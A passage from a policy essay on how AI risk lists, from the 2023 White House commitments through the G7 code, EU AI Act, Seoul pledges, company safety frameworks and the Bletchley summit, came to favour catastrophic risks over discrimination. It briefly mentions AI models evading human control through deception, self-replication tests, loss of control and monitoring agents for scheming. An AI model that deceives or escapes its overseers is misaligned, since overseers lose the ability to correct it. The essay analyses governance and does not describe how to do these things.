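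The G7 code of conduct clearly draws on the July text. In both, the cyber item ends by noting that such capabilities "might be appropriate to include in a system" because they help defenders. Both call for bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, and for a hidden label on AI-made content that identifies the model but not the user. Inflection, which had signed the July commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on them.

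The White House had publicly promised in July to work with allies on an international code, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said he looked forward to seeing the commitments included in talks about one. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe a wider set of sources for the G7's code, which aligns closely with existing policies across the group's members. Those policies could account for the additions on privacy and human rights. The G7 also softened the language. Companies had promised in July to "ensure" significant attention to the listed risks, whereas the code asks them to devote attention "as appropriate".

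A shared punctuation mistake links the G7 code to the AI Act. The July text refers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 code omits the comma after "design", leaving the meaningless phrase "design acquisition", and Recital 110 of the AI Act does the same. The recital also says that barriers could be lowered "including for weapons development", which makes more sense as a leftover from the G7 code, where "including for" introduced non-state actors. Scholars use shared errors like these to trace copies of old manuscripts, because two people rarely make the same meaningless mistake independently.

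The EU's drafters acknowledged that they were summarising "international approaches", so the copying was not improper. But a list agreed between the White House and seven American companies reached European legislation within about a year. Governments that repeat the list are therefore not independently confirming its merits, and any influence companies had on the original would have spread without further lobbying. The same copying put discrimination among the risks named in the AI Act. The EU's drafters left out the reminder that hacking tools have defensive uses, which was the phrase in the cyber item most useful to a company selling them. They also took a phrase about control and alignment with human intent from the declaration that governments signed at the British summit in November 2023.

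The order's definition of a dual-use model covers models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The weapons and cyber items resemble the July list, but biosecurity specialists commonly talked about lowering barriers, and the July text has no item on deception.

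The order's definition may have come from research. The extreme-risks paper by Shevlane and colleagues listed deception beside weapons and cyber offence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) proposed that developers assess models for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, which is roughly the division in the order's definition. Staff of AI companies helped write both papers. If officials drew on them, companies influenced the definition through research rather than through the White House negotiations. But similar subject matter is weaker evidence of borrowing than a shared mistake, and officials could have arrived at the same three dangers through their own advisers.

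### Where discrimination disappeared

The executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first of these texts to leave out discrimination. It also required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Until the standards agency NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, their reports had to include the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These match the first four items of the July list, in the same order, but the fifth, bias and discrimination, is missing.

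The matching order makes it likely that whoever wrote this passage had the July list in view and left off the end. The G7 published its code on the same day, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), and its list included discrimination. The United States belongs to the G7, so its government endorsed a list with discrimination and issued one without it that day. Officials must have thought discrimination belonged in one kind of document and not the other, since they can hardly have changed their minds about whether the harm was real.

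The rest of the order supports this. Its opening paragraph listed fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation before it mentioned national security. A section on civil rights required the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. The housing department had 180 days to explain how civil rights law applied to tenant screening and to algorithms that deliver housing adverts. Other sections covered workers, patients and consumers.

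However, the order imposed very different duties for the two kinds of harm. Developers of powerful models had to report on weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. On discrimination, the order mostly told agencies to write guidance for employers, landlords and courts, and it only "encouraged" two financial regulators to consider requiring lenders to check their models for bias. It did not require companies to report bias in their models to the government. This arrangement suited the frontier companies, as the critics would expect.

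The reporting duty's focus on catastrophic risks rather than discrimination can be explained without company pressure. The duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Officials could use it to demand test results about pathogens far more easily than results about biased hiring advice. Existing discrimination laws mostly apply to the employer or landlord who makes the decision, rather than the AI developer.

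But that explanation is incomplete, because the order's definition of red-teaming included the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and officials still left bias tests out of the interim list. NIST could have used the definition to bring them back in later guidance. The outcome is also closer to Amodei's ranking than to the unranked list his company had signed, though that does not show that he persuaded anyone.

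### The Seoul commitments

The commitments that companies themselves signed in Seoul in May 2024 no longer included discrimination. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks "focused on severe risks", with thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

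One paragraph restates all eight July commitments in their original order, often word for word, but leaves out the parts about discrimination. Companies would still report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but the paragraph no longer mentions fairness and bias. They would also still prioritise research on societal risks, but no longer specifically on discrimination and privacy.

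Some of this could be shortening, since whoever condensed the July text also cut the mention of watermarking and most of the detail on information sharing. But shortening doesn't explain the change to the testing pledge as well. In July, companies promised red-teaming for "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns", and in Seoul they promised it for "severe and novel threats". The new phrase excludes most discrimination, which is not novel and is not severe as frontier policy uses the word.

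The Seoul text also leaves out biological and chemical weapons. Governments named them at the summit in a separate statement, in which 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build such weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Companies then decided in their own frameworks which risks counted as severe. As with the July commitments, it is unclear who wrote the Seoul ones. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, labels them a private-sector proposal, but its editors had not yet checked that entry, and two governments announced the text.

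### Who supplied the July list

The case that companies supplied the template is strongest for self-replication. The Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for it with OpenAI's cooperation, and the subject was little known outside a small group of researchers. The official who spoke to reporters in May did not raise it. Anthropic's briefings to American officials may also have helped put biological weapons on the list. Company negotiators also appear to have added the reminder that cyber capabilities can be useful in a product and the exemption for every model already released.

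Other items appear to have come from officials. Neuberger had raised cyber risks and watermarking with companies in April. Matheny had already warned senators about AI-designed weapons. Discrimination was central to the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and in May the official mentioned it without prompting. Smith credited the *Blueprint* and NIST's risk framework when Microsoft signed.

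The most plausible account is that officials insisted on the societal items, companies and evaluators contributed self-replication, and both sides already cared about weapons and cyberattacks. If so, the companies influenced the list mainly by adding to it and narrowing the range of models it covered, and they did not use their influence to get discrimination removed. Drafts or emails from June 2023 could disprove this account.

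Discrimination was in the July commitments, which needed the companies' agreement, and was first left off the developers' list in the executive order, which did not. This also counts against the simplest form of the critics' claim. Companies could still have lobbied officials over the order, but officials did not have to settle for what the companies would sign. The Seoul commitments fit the critics' account better, since they needed the companies' consent and their wording narrowed in a direction that suited the companies. In Europe, Recital 110 still named bias, discrimination and privacy even after drafters of the EU's code of practice made them optional. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT, attacked this contradiction.

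### After the repeal

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended both the reporting duty for developers and the order's instructions on civil rights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that some of the rescinded order's tasks returned in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, which it describes as an attempt to expand voluntary national security oversight of advanced models without formal licensing.

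Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the government should examine. Officials must work with AI developers to design the voluntary framework for giving the government access to those models. Companies' part in drafting, which had to be inferred in 2023, is now official policy, but outsiders will find it harder to trace. Forlini (2026) reported in *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed* that several large technology companies reviewed a draft in Washington in August 2026 and that the White House had no plans to publish it, so only the companies that might take part would know the details.

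## The Frontier Model Forum and the companies' own safety frameworks

Officials and companies negotiated the July 2023 commitments, which covered discrimination as a risk. Each company writes its own safety framework and decides which risks to cover, so the frameworks show what companies choose when they don't need anyone else's agreement. That choice now has legal weight because California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

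### An industry body

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announcement and one day after Amodei's Senate testimony. In their joint announcement, published by OpenAI as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the companies said they would advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with governments, academics and civil society, and support uses of AI such as early cancer detection. They promised to address "a wide range of potential risks" but mentioned neither weapons nor discrimination.

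The Forum's scope is narrower today. According to its *Our mission* page, it focuses mainly on significant risks to public safety and security, including CBRN and advanced cyber threats. Its *Publications* page lists 24 briefs, technical reports and research updates up to July 2026. Nine of the titles mention biological, nuclear or cyber risks, and none mentions discrimination, privacy or jobs. Most of the other 15 publications are about testing, thresholds or security. Titles are a rough guide to contents, but they show what the staff worked on.

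Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six. Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on its operating board. The founders had promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's current description of its governance includes only the operating board.

Some observers expected the Forum to influence policy. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who wrote a book on lobbying, told Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, that any organisation that tries to influence policymaking can be said to lobby. He added that lawmakers would have to rely on people who knew how the models worked, and that it was the lawmakers' job to prevent undue influence.

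The Forum says it does not lobby, which may be accurate if lobbying means supporting or opposing a particular bill, but an organization can set an agenda without doing either. The Forum has answered government requests for comment on model misuse, chemical and biological models, and the Trump administration's AI action plan. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, promised a House subcommittee in June 2026 that he would not advocate specific policy measures. In the same statement (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026), he urged policymakers to build on existing channels for sharing information rather than create new institutions, and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law.

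He also told the subcommittee that efforts to secure American infrastructure would fail without action against adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without its owner's permission. The copy gains the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards, so the security concern is real. Distillation also lets competitors cheaply reproduce what the Forum's members sell, so the commercial interest is easier to see here than with biological weapons.

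The Forum also pays for research. In October 2023 its four founding companies announced a fund of more than $10 million, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the fund's philanthropic backers, including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round.

The fund's subjects closely follow the list. Its later calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The eleven grantees received more than $5 million in total. They include Apollo Research, for software that monitors AI agents for scheming, and the California Institute of Technology, for work on detecting dangerous proteins. The Meridian Institute, an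 outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the money directly since then.

The companies' fund is smaller than what Open Philanthropy gave RAND alone in spring 2023. It has paid for useful tests, such as one of how well models troubleshoot virology experiments, but it is too small to explain why the field exists.

### The frameworks of 2023

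Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and modelled it on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling pathogens. Level 1 covered systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. A Level 2 model might give instructions for a weapon, but they would be too unreliable to be useful or no better than what a search engine could find. A Level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or show early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without the protections for its level.

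The policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. This definition left out nearly all discrimination.

OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated high in any category after safeguards, and would stop developing one that still rated critical.

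Anthropic published its policy six weeks before President Biden's executive order, so the company was not complying with a government list. It had spent that year studying biological misuse with Gryphon, and its policy focused on that danger. By the time sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, there were two prominent examples to copy.

### Criteria that came after the frameworks

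On 18 June 2025, almost two years after the first framework, the Forum published its explanation of why frameworks cover some risks and leave out others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features that make a risk suitable:

- **Heightened marginal risk.** The model adds danger beyond what similarly effective existing tools already allow, for example by enabling low-skilled people to make chemical weapons.
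- **Severity and scale.** The harm to public safety and security could be severe and widespread, meaning severe harm to many people or economic damage of tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility.** A credible pathway leads to extreme harm, even if that harm is unlikely.
- **Velocity and irreversibility.** The effects could be instantaneous, or impossible to undo once they begin, and typically arrive without adequate warning.

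The Forum then names three domains where it sees consensus emerging: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. As evidence, it notes that every member's framework covers at least two of the three. The Forum says experts in academia and government helped refine the frameworks, but the agreement it documents is among the companies that fund it.

The criteria cannot have produced the list, since members had already chosen their categories. The Forum was describing and explaining what its members had in common, so it was unlikely to find that one of their categories failed the criteria. The reasoning could still be sincere, since judges often state a principle only after deciding several cases, and Anthropic's 2023 definition already included severity and marginal risk. But the criteria are weak evidence that anyone compared the listed risks with other candidates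 before choosing them.

Applying the criteria to risks outside the list would better test whether they affect which risks are included. The Forum suggests using them on newly identified risks, but companies have made few plans to look for any. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks.

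### Discrimination under the four criteria

Suppose a government uses a frontier model to decide who receives welfare benefits, and the model refuses a million eligible people, mostly from ethnic minorities. No framework addresses exactly this case, but something similar has happened with simpler software. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

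The example easily meets the credibility criterion because the pathway to harm is known and parts of it have already occurred. By contrast, the Forum concedes that developers rely on limited evidence when they judge pathways to extreme harm.

The severity of the harm depends on how it is measured. If each person loses $10,000 a year, the total is $10 billion a year, or $30 billion if the error lasts three years. That would meet the Forum's financial yardstick. Losing an income is also a severe harm, and a million people would suffer it. But the criterion refers to "public safety and security", which most readers would not take to include a wrongful refusal of benefits. In the British government's risk register, which the Forum cites as a model, an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The benefits case would meet such a test only because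 of the financial losses.

Marginal risk is a harder obstacle. Officials and older software already discriminate, so a company could argue that its model is just another way of making the same mistakes. But if several employers or agencies used the same model, a person whom one of them wrongly rejected might be rejected by all, whereas human officials make different errors. Whether the model adds risk therefore depends on whether one compares it with a single official or with the whole system it replaces.

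The criterion on velocity and irreversibility excludes the example most clearly. Each refusal takes effect at once, but the total harm builds up over months, and officials could switch the model off and repay the money. A family that had lost its home in the meantime could not simply get it back, so some of the harm would be irreversible, but people would complain long before the total reached $30 billion. The Dutch parents did complain, but officials did not act for years, which suggests that warning signs protect people less than the criterion implies.

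On a strict reading, the benefits model fails the speed criterion and probably the marginal risk criterion. A more generous reading could still include it, because the Forum says only that effects "could be" instantaneous "or potentially" irreversible.

The Forum also argues, outside the numbered criteria, that countries generally acknowledge the risks in frameworks and may have treaties on them, while cultural factors might shape how people perceive other AI risks. This fits biological weapons well, but it is a poor reason for leaving out discrimination. More than 180 states have joined the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, about as many as have joined the convention against biological weapons. No comparable treaty covers the loss of control of AI.

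A better defence is that the frameworks' remedy suits some harms better than others. A framework makes a company test a model and hold it back if it is too dangerous, which suits harms that nobody can undo after release. Discrimination depends heavily on who uses the model and for what, so an audit of a benefits agency that uses the model might find it sooner than a laboratory test would. The Forum adds that many companies have other policies for a broad range of risks. But a company can change those policies quietly, while California can fine it for breaking its framework.

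### Cyber offence and loss of control under the same criteria

Cyber offence now meets the credibility criterion about as well as discrimination does. Meserole told Congress that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents for tasks from reconnaissance to data theft, and that unsophisticated criminals had sold ransomware written by AI. He warned that as attacks became cheaper, attackers would target small water utilities and hospitals that were once hardly worth a skilled attacker's time. This is also an argument about marginal risk, since AI would widen the range of targets worth attacking.

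Most cyberattacks are neither catastrophic nor permanent, though, because victims can usually restore their systems. The category meets the last criterion mainly because an attack on several critical systems could spread quickly. It fits less well with the requirement that risks lack adequate warning. Meserole stressed that models' hacking abilities had followed a steady trend for nearly two years and "should not have come as a surprise".

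Loss of control, by contrast, would be irreversible almost by definition, and it easily meets the marginal-risk criterion because it is an entirely new kind of risk. Its weak point in June 2025 was credibility. The Frontier Model Forum itself called autonomous-behaviour risks "entirely novel" and said they lacked established methods of assessment. Stronger evidence since then could justify keeping the category, but it cannot explain why companies included it in 2023.

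The third domain also covers systems that speed up AI research. The Forum worries that these systems could leave less time to deal with other dangers. Automated research makes other catastrophes more likely or harder to prevent, so the severity of this risk depends on how severe those catastrophes would be.

The criteria can include all three listed domains only because they do not require the same kind of evidence for each. They can exclude a harm that has already happened because officials could reverse it, and include an unprecedented one because its worst case is so large. This is a defensible way to plan for extreme events, but it gives companies more responsibility for hypothetical damage than for damage their customers may already be causing.

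### What individual companies chose

The frameworks differ more than the Forum's talk of consensus suggests. The table shows the risk categories of the Forum's six members and two non-members, in the versions that METR compared in December 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

| Company and version | Weapons | Cyber offence | Autonomy or AI research | Manipulation | Discrimination |
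|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 | CBRN | Yes, but still provisional | Automated AI research | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2 | Biological and chemical | Yes | AI self-improvement | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | CBRN | Yes | AI research and misalignment | Yes | No |
| Meta | Biological and chemical | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Yes | Advanced autonomy | No | No |
| Amazon | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research | No | No |
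| NVIDIA | CBRN | Yes | No separate category | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Malware | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI's entry changed the most. Its 2023 framework tracked persuasion, the only category in which it rated its GPT-4o model above low risk in August 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how its models should behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

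OpenAI's old framework would have stopped it from releasing a model that remained too persuasive after safeguards. The measures that replaced this rule don't limit how persuasive a model may become. A ban on political campaigning restricts what customers may do with the model, and an investigation usually starts after someone has misused it. The lack of a limit suits a company whose customers may want a persuasive model for marketing and sales.

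OpenAI also had a principled explanation. Its new framework tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Persuading a population usually takes time, and the effect is hard to measure outside a laboratory. Apart from "measurable", these tests closely resemble the four criteria that the Forum published two months later. OpenAI belongs to the Forum, so one list probably influenced the other or both came from the same discussions, but the dates alone don't show which.

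The same revision weakens the idea that OpenAI was simply playing up catastrophic risks. It moved nuclear and radiological threats and self-replicating models to a lower tier of subjects for further research, and it left persuasion out of both tiers. The two demoted subjects were on the White House or Seoul-era lists of government concerns, and self-replication had been one of the companies' most likely contributions to the July 2023 list.

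Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025, two months after the EU's code of practice made assessing that risk compulsory. Regulators may therefore have influenced Google's list, the reverse of what the critics describe.

Two companies outside the Forum, NVIDIA and Cohere, include discrimination in their frameworks. NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at-scale", and a model that raises this risk must go to an independent AI ethics committee for review, according to Silva and Oduro. Cohere's covers harm in ordinary use, including illegal discriminatory outcomes. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which could face lawsuits over such outcomes, so its choice may be as commercial as the others'. Including a risk also does not guarantee strong protection. Cohere's framework scored 8%, the lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

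The frameworks are also weak on the risks they do cover. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. They found that companies often wrote that they "may consider" a pause, defined unacceptable risk vaguely, and offered research plans instead of safeguards against loss of control. They used demanding criteria from industries with decades of practice, and they scored what companies had written rather than what they did. They also note that a company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

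Part of the weakness comes from measuring marginal risk against a moving baseline. If a rival releases a dangerous model, the next company's model adds less danger. OpenAI may then relax its safeguards if it confirms that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase and says publicly what it has done. Google warns that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether others adopt them. Several small increases in risk can then add up to a large one without any company crossing its own threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". In the version of its framework that the Forum examined, Anthropic avoided part of this problem by measuring a model's initial risk against a fixed 2023 baseline.

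Companies therefore chose the list of risks but kept their freedom to decide how to act on it. This is consistent with the suspicion that they would rather discuss catastrophe than accept firm limits, and with the Forum's own explanation that the science is too immature for precise promises. If the Forum is right, promises should become firmer in later versions as methods improve. Stelling and colleagues found that some promises had become weaker, without clear justification.

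### The effect on research

Research is one place to look for signs that the companies' priorities spread beyond their own policies. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from a set of 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities.

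Company research increasingly focused on work done before release, such as aligning and testing models, while attention to deployment-stage issues such as bias declined. Strauss and colleagues also found gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features. Critics would predict this pattern, and the companies' frameworks also leave out some of the neglected topics.

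But a count of papers covers only what companies publish. A company might test for bias before every release and keep the results private, perhaps to avoid lawsuits. Alignment also became more commercially useful in these years because it makes chatbots follow instructions, so companies could have shifted their research toward it without trying to influence anyone.

Silva and Oduro classified conference papers from the wider field. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers (1,213). The sharpest change came between 2023 and 2024, when safety's share rose from 1.5% to 4.0%.

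The growth of safety research did not shrink ethics research across the field. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, and their share stayed between 5% and 7%. At the main machine learning and language conferences, however, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025. Researchers may have written as much about discrimination as they would have otherwise, but their work made up a smaller part of what colleagues saw at the largest conferences.

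Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72% were about interpretability (the study of how models work inside), red-teaming, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, and just one of those was about biological risk. The main programmes of these conferences therefore include very little work on the companies' list of catastrophic risks. The count excludes workshops, preprints and company reports, which probably contain much more of this work.

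Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people, against 78% of ethics abstracts. They defined ethics research as the study of harms that AI causes to people and groups, which almost guaranteed a high figure for ethics. Their coding rules also did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as social harm, so a safety abstract about preventing a pandemic could fall among the 89% that mentioned none. The figures show how differently the two fields describe their work, but they do not show that safety researchers are indifferent to people.

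Silva and Oduro checked their language model's labels against those of a second model, which agreed on 85% of the labels for social harm. One of the researchers reviewed 131 disagreements by hand and found the original label right in 96 of them. The least reliable label decided whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper for it to count, so the totals are less certain than the broad trend. The check would also have missed errors that both models made.

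Neither study shows that companies caused the change. The Forum's fund began its first round of grants in April 2024, too late to have produced most of that year's papers. By then, the release of ChatGPT had drawn thousands of researchers to language models. To separate these causes, someone would have to trace individual researchers' funding and employers, and compare those who took company money with similar researchers who did not.

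Companies also influence research by controlling access to records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues recommend opening such data to outside researchers. Academics can test a public model for dangerous knowledge themselves, but they cannot easily find out how it evaluated a million job applicants.

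## Lists written by governments and scientists in Britain, China and internationally

A week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government published a discussion paper that covered job losses and discrimination before weapons. Officials wrote the paper as background for the delegates, but they had already decided to focus the summit on fewer risks. Neither the paper nor the document setting the summit's scope needed a company's signature, so the difference between them is evidence of what officials chose to leave out.

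### The discussion paper and the summit

The UK government's *Frontier AI* divided the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The societal harms were unreliable information, disruption of the labour market, and bias in decisions about jobs, loans and health care. The paper noted that removing race and gender from training data generally fails to cure bias, because a model can infer both from names and locations. Misuse meant biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. People might lose control of AI by handing it more and more decisions until taking them back became too difficult, or because a system itself sought influence. The paper called the risk of a catastrophic loss of control "hotly disputed".

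AI companies had reason to dislike parts of the paper. Officials compared developers with polluters, who suffer only part of the harm they cause and so spend too little on preventing it. They warned that a few developers might dominate the market and leave people with less control over their personal data. They also described discrimination by a model as a kind of alignment problem, because the model behaves in a way its developers did not intend. On that view, people working on alignment should also work on bias. Yet they named the loss of public trust in AI as the "overarching risk", because it would deny people the technology's benefits, and any AI company would share that judgement.

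Eight outside experts commented on a draft. Three worked for AI companies: Sara Hooker at Cohere's research arm, William Isaac at Google DeepMind and Irene Solaiman at Hugging Face. The others included Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about claims made for AI.

The summit's scope was much narrower. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, named two areas of focus, misuse and loss of control. Officials acknowledged misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, but thought existing international processes and national policies dealt with these best. For the UK, they pointed to a white paper on AI regulation that relied on existing regulators instead of a new law.

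This division of labour is reasonable, since Britain already had a law on discrimination but none on dangerous models. But officials did not apply it consistently. One of the international processes they mentioned was the G7's. Its code of conduct, published two days before the summit opened, covered weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models as well as discrimination. If work elsewhere was a reason to leave a subject out, officials should have left out weapons too.

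The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the agenda for the two-day meeting, listed four sessions on risk. Three were about misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament, was about AI's effects on society, including disrupted elections, bias and global inequality. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the chairs' summaries, her group concluded that AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The group had borrowed the vocabulary of people who worried about extinction. In its closing statement as host, the UK government still reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing", and mentioned the discussion of wider societal effects separately.

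Companies had early access to the people who made these choices. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). In a joint statement quoted by The National (2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". When formal preparations for the summit began in September, Sunak's representatives started talks with other countries and several frontier companies, while the technology secretary held a roundtable for civil society groups.

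The government was concerned about these risks before that meeting. Its national strategy of 2021 had already mentioned AI whose goals differ from human ones, and the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) worked on the risks of frontier AI with more than 50 experts from April to September 2023. A second report published before the summit drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government. By October, officials had left some subjects to be handled elsewhere, including false information, which the executives had agreed to name in May. In Britain, as in the United States that year, the text that companies had agreed to was the broader one. This is the opposite of what the critics would predict, though a single sentence in a joint statement is slim evidence for a pattern.

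The summit also reached conclusions that a company would not have asked for. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the session on loss of control. Her group found that existing models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule it out for future ones, and it raised the possibility of restrictions on frontier development or even a partial pause. Delegates who discussed company safety frameworks called them a baseline that could not replace government standards and regulation.

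On weapons, delegates went further than the evidence by concluding that the latest models made attacks "slightly easier" for unsophisticated people. The discussion paper had left open whether models gave any more help than a web search, because no study had controlled for that. RAND's controlled study, published two months later, found no significant difference.

### Who was at Bletchley

On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners criticised the summit in an open letter to Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 48 British unions, and the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists signatories including American and European trade union federations, Amnesty International, Privacy International,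 Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

They called the summit a "closed door event" and said it was too concerned with remote risks from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their own list of harms included workers dismissed by an algorithm, people unfairly profiled for a loan because of their identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, and artists and small businesses squeezed out by a handful of companies. They argued that dealing with these problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks. American officials had made much the same argument in 2016 and again in May 2023.

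The guest list supports only part of the complaint. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 companies and related organisations. Half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). AI Now, Mozilla and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, all signed the letter and attended the summit. But the list included no trade unions, although the unions that signed the letter represented tens of millions of workers.

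Several of the civil society guests already worked on catastrophic risks, which a count of seats also fails to show. Open Philanthropy had a seat, and so did RAND, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI, all of which it had funded. These groups were independent of the companies to varying degrees, but they already considered weapons and loss of control the top risks.

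Palantir and Helsing, which sell AI to armed forces, also attended. None of the sessions was about military uses of AI. Khlaaf and colleagues criticise this omission, though governments had their own reasons for it.

Abby Burke of Open Rights Group accused the government of letting businesses that profit from AI set its agenda. Peta Masters, a researcher quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), worried that frontier developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists. Both were judging who benefited, and neither identified a change that a company made to the programme. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, agreed that the summit had moved long-term risks to the front of the safety debate, but called it a substantive contribution to governing AI.

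### From safety to security

Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit and gave it a broader job than the summit's. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, reported that Sunak had asked it to examine how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services. The institute had invited grant applications on these subjects.

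On 14 February 2025 the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would form a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to work on these crimes. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

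Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the work would not change. In a statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The grant applications make that hard to accept. Discrimination had been a minor part of the institute's work and was now outside its remit. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) pointed to other programmes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects that reduce bias. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told The Independent in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms.

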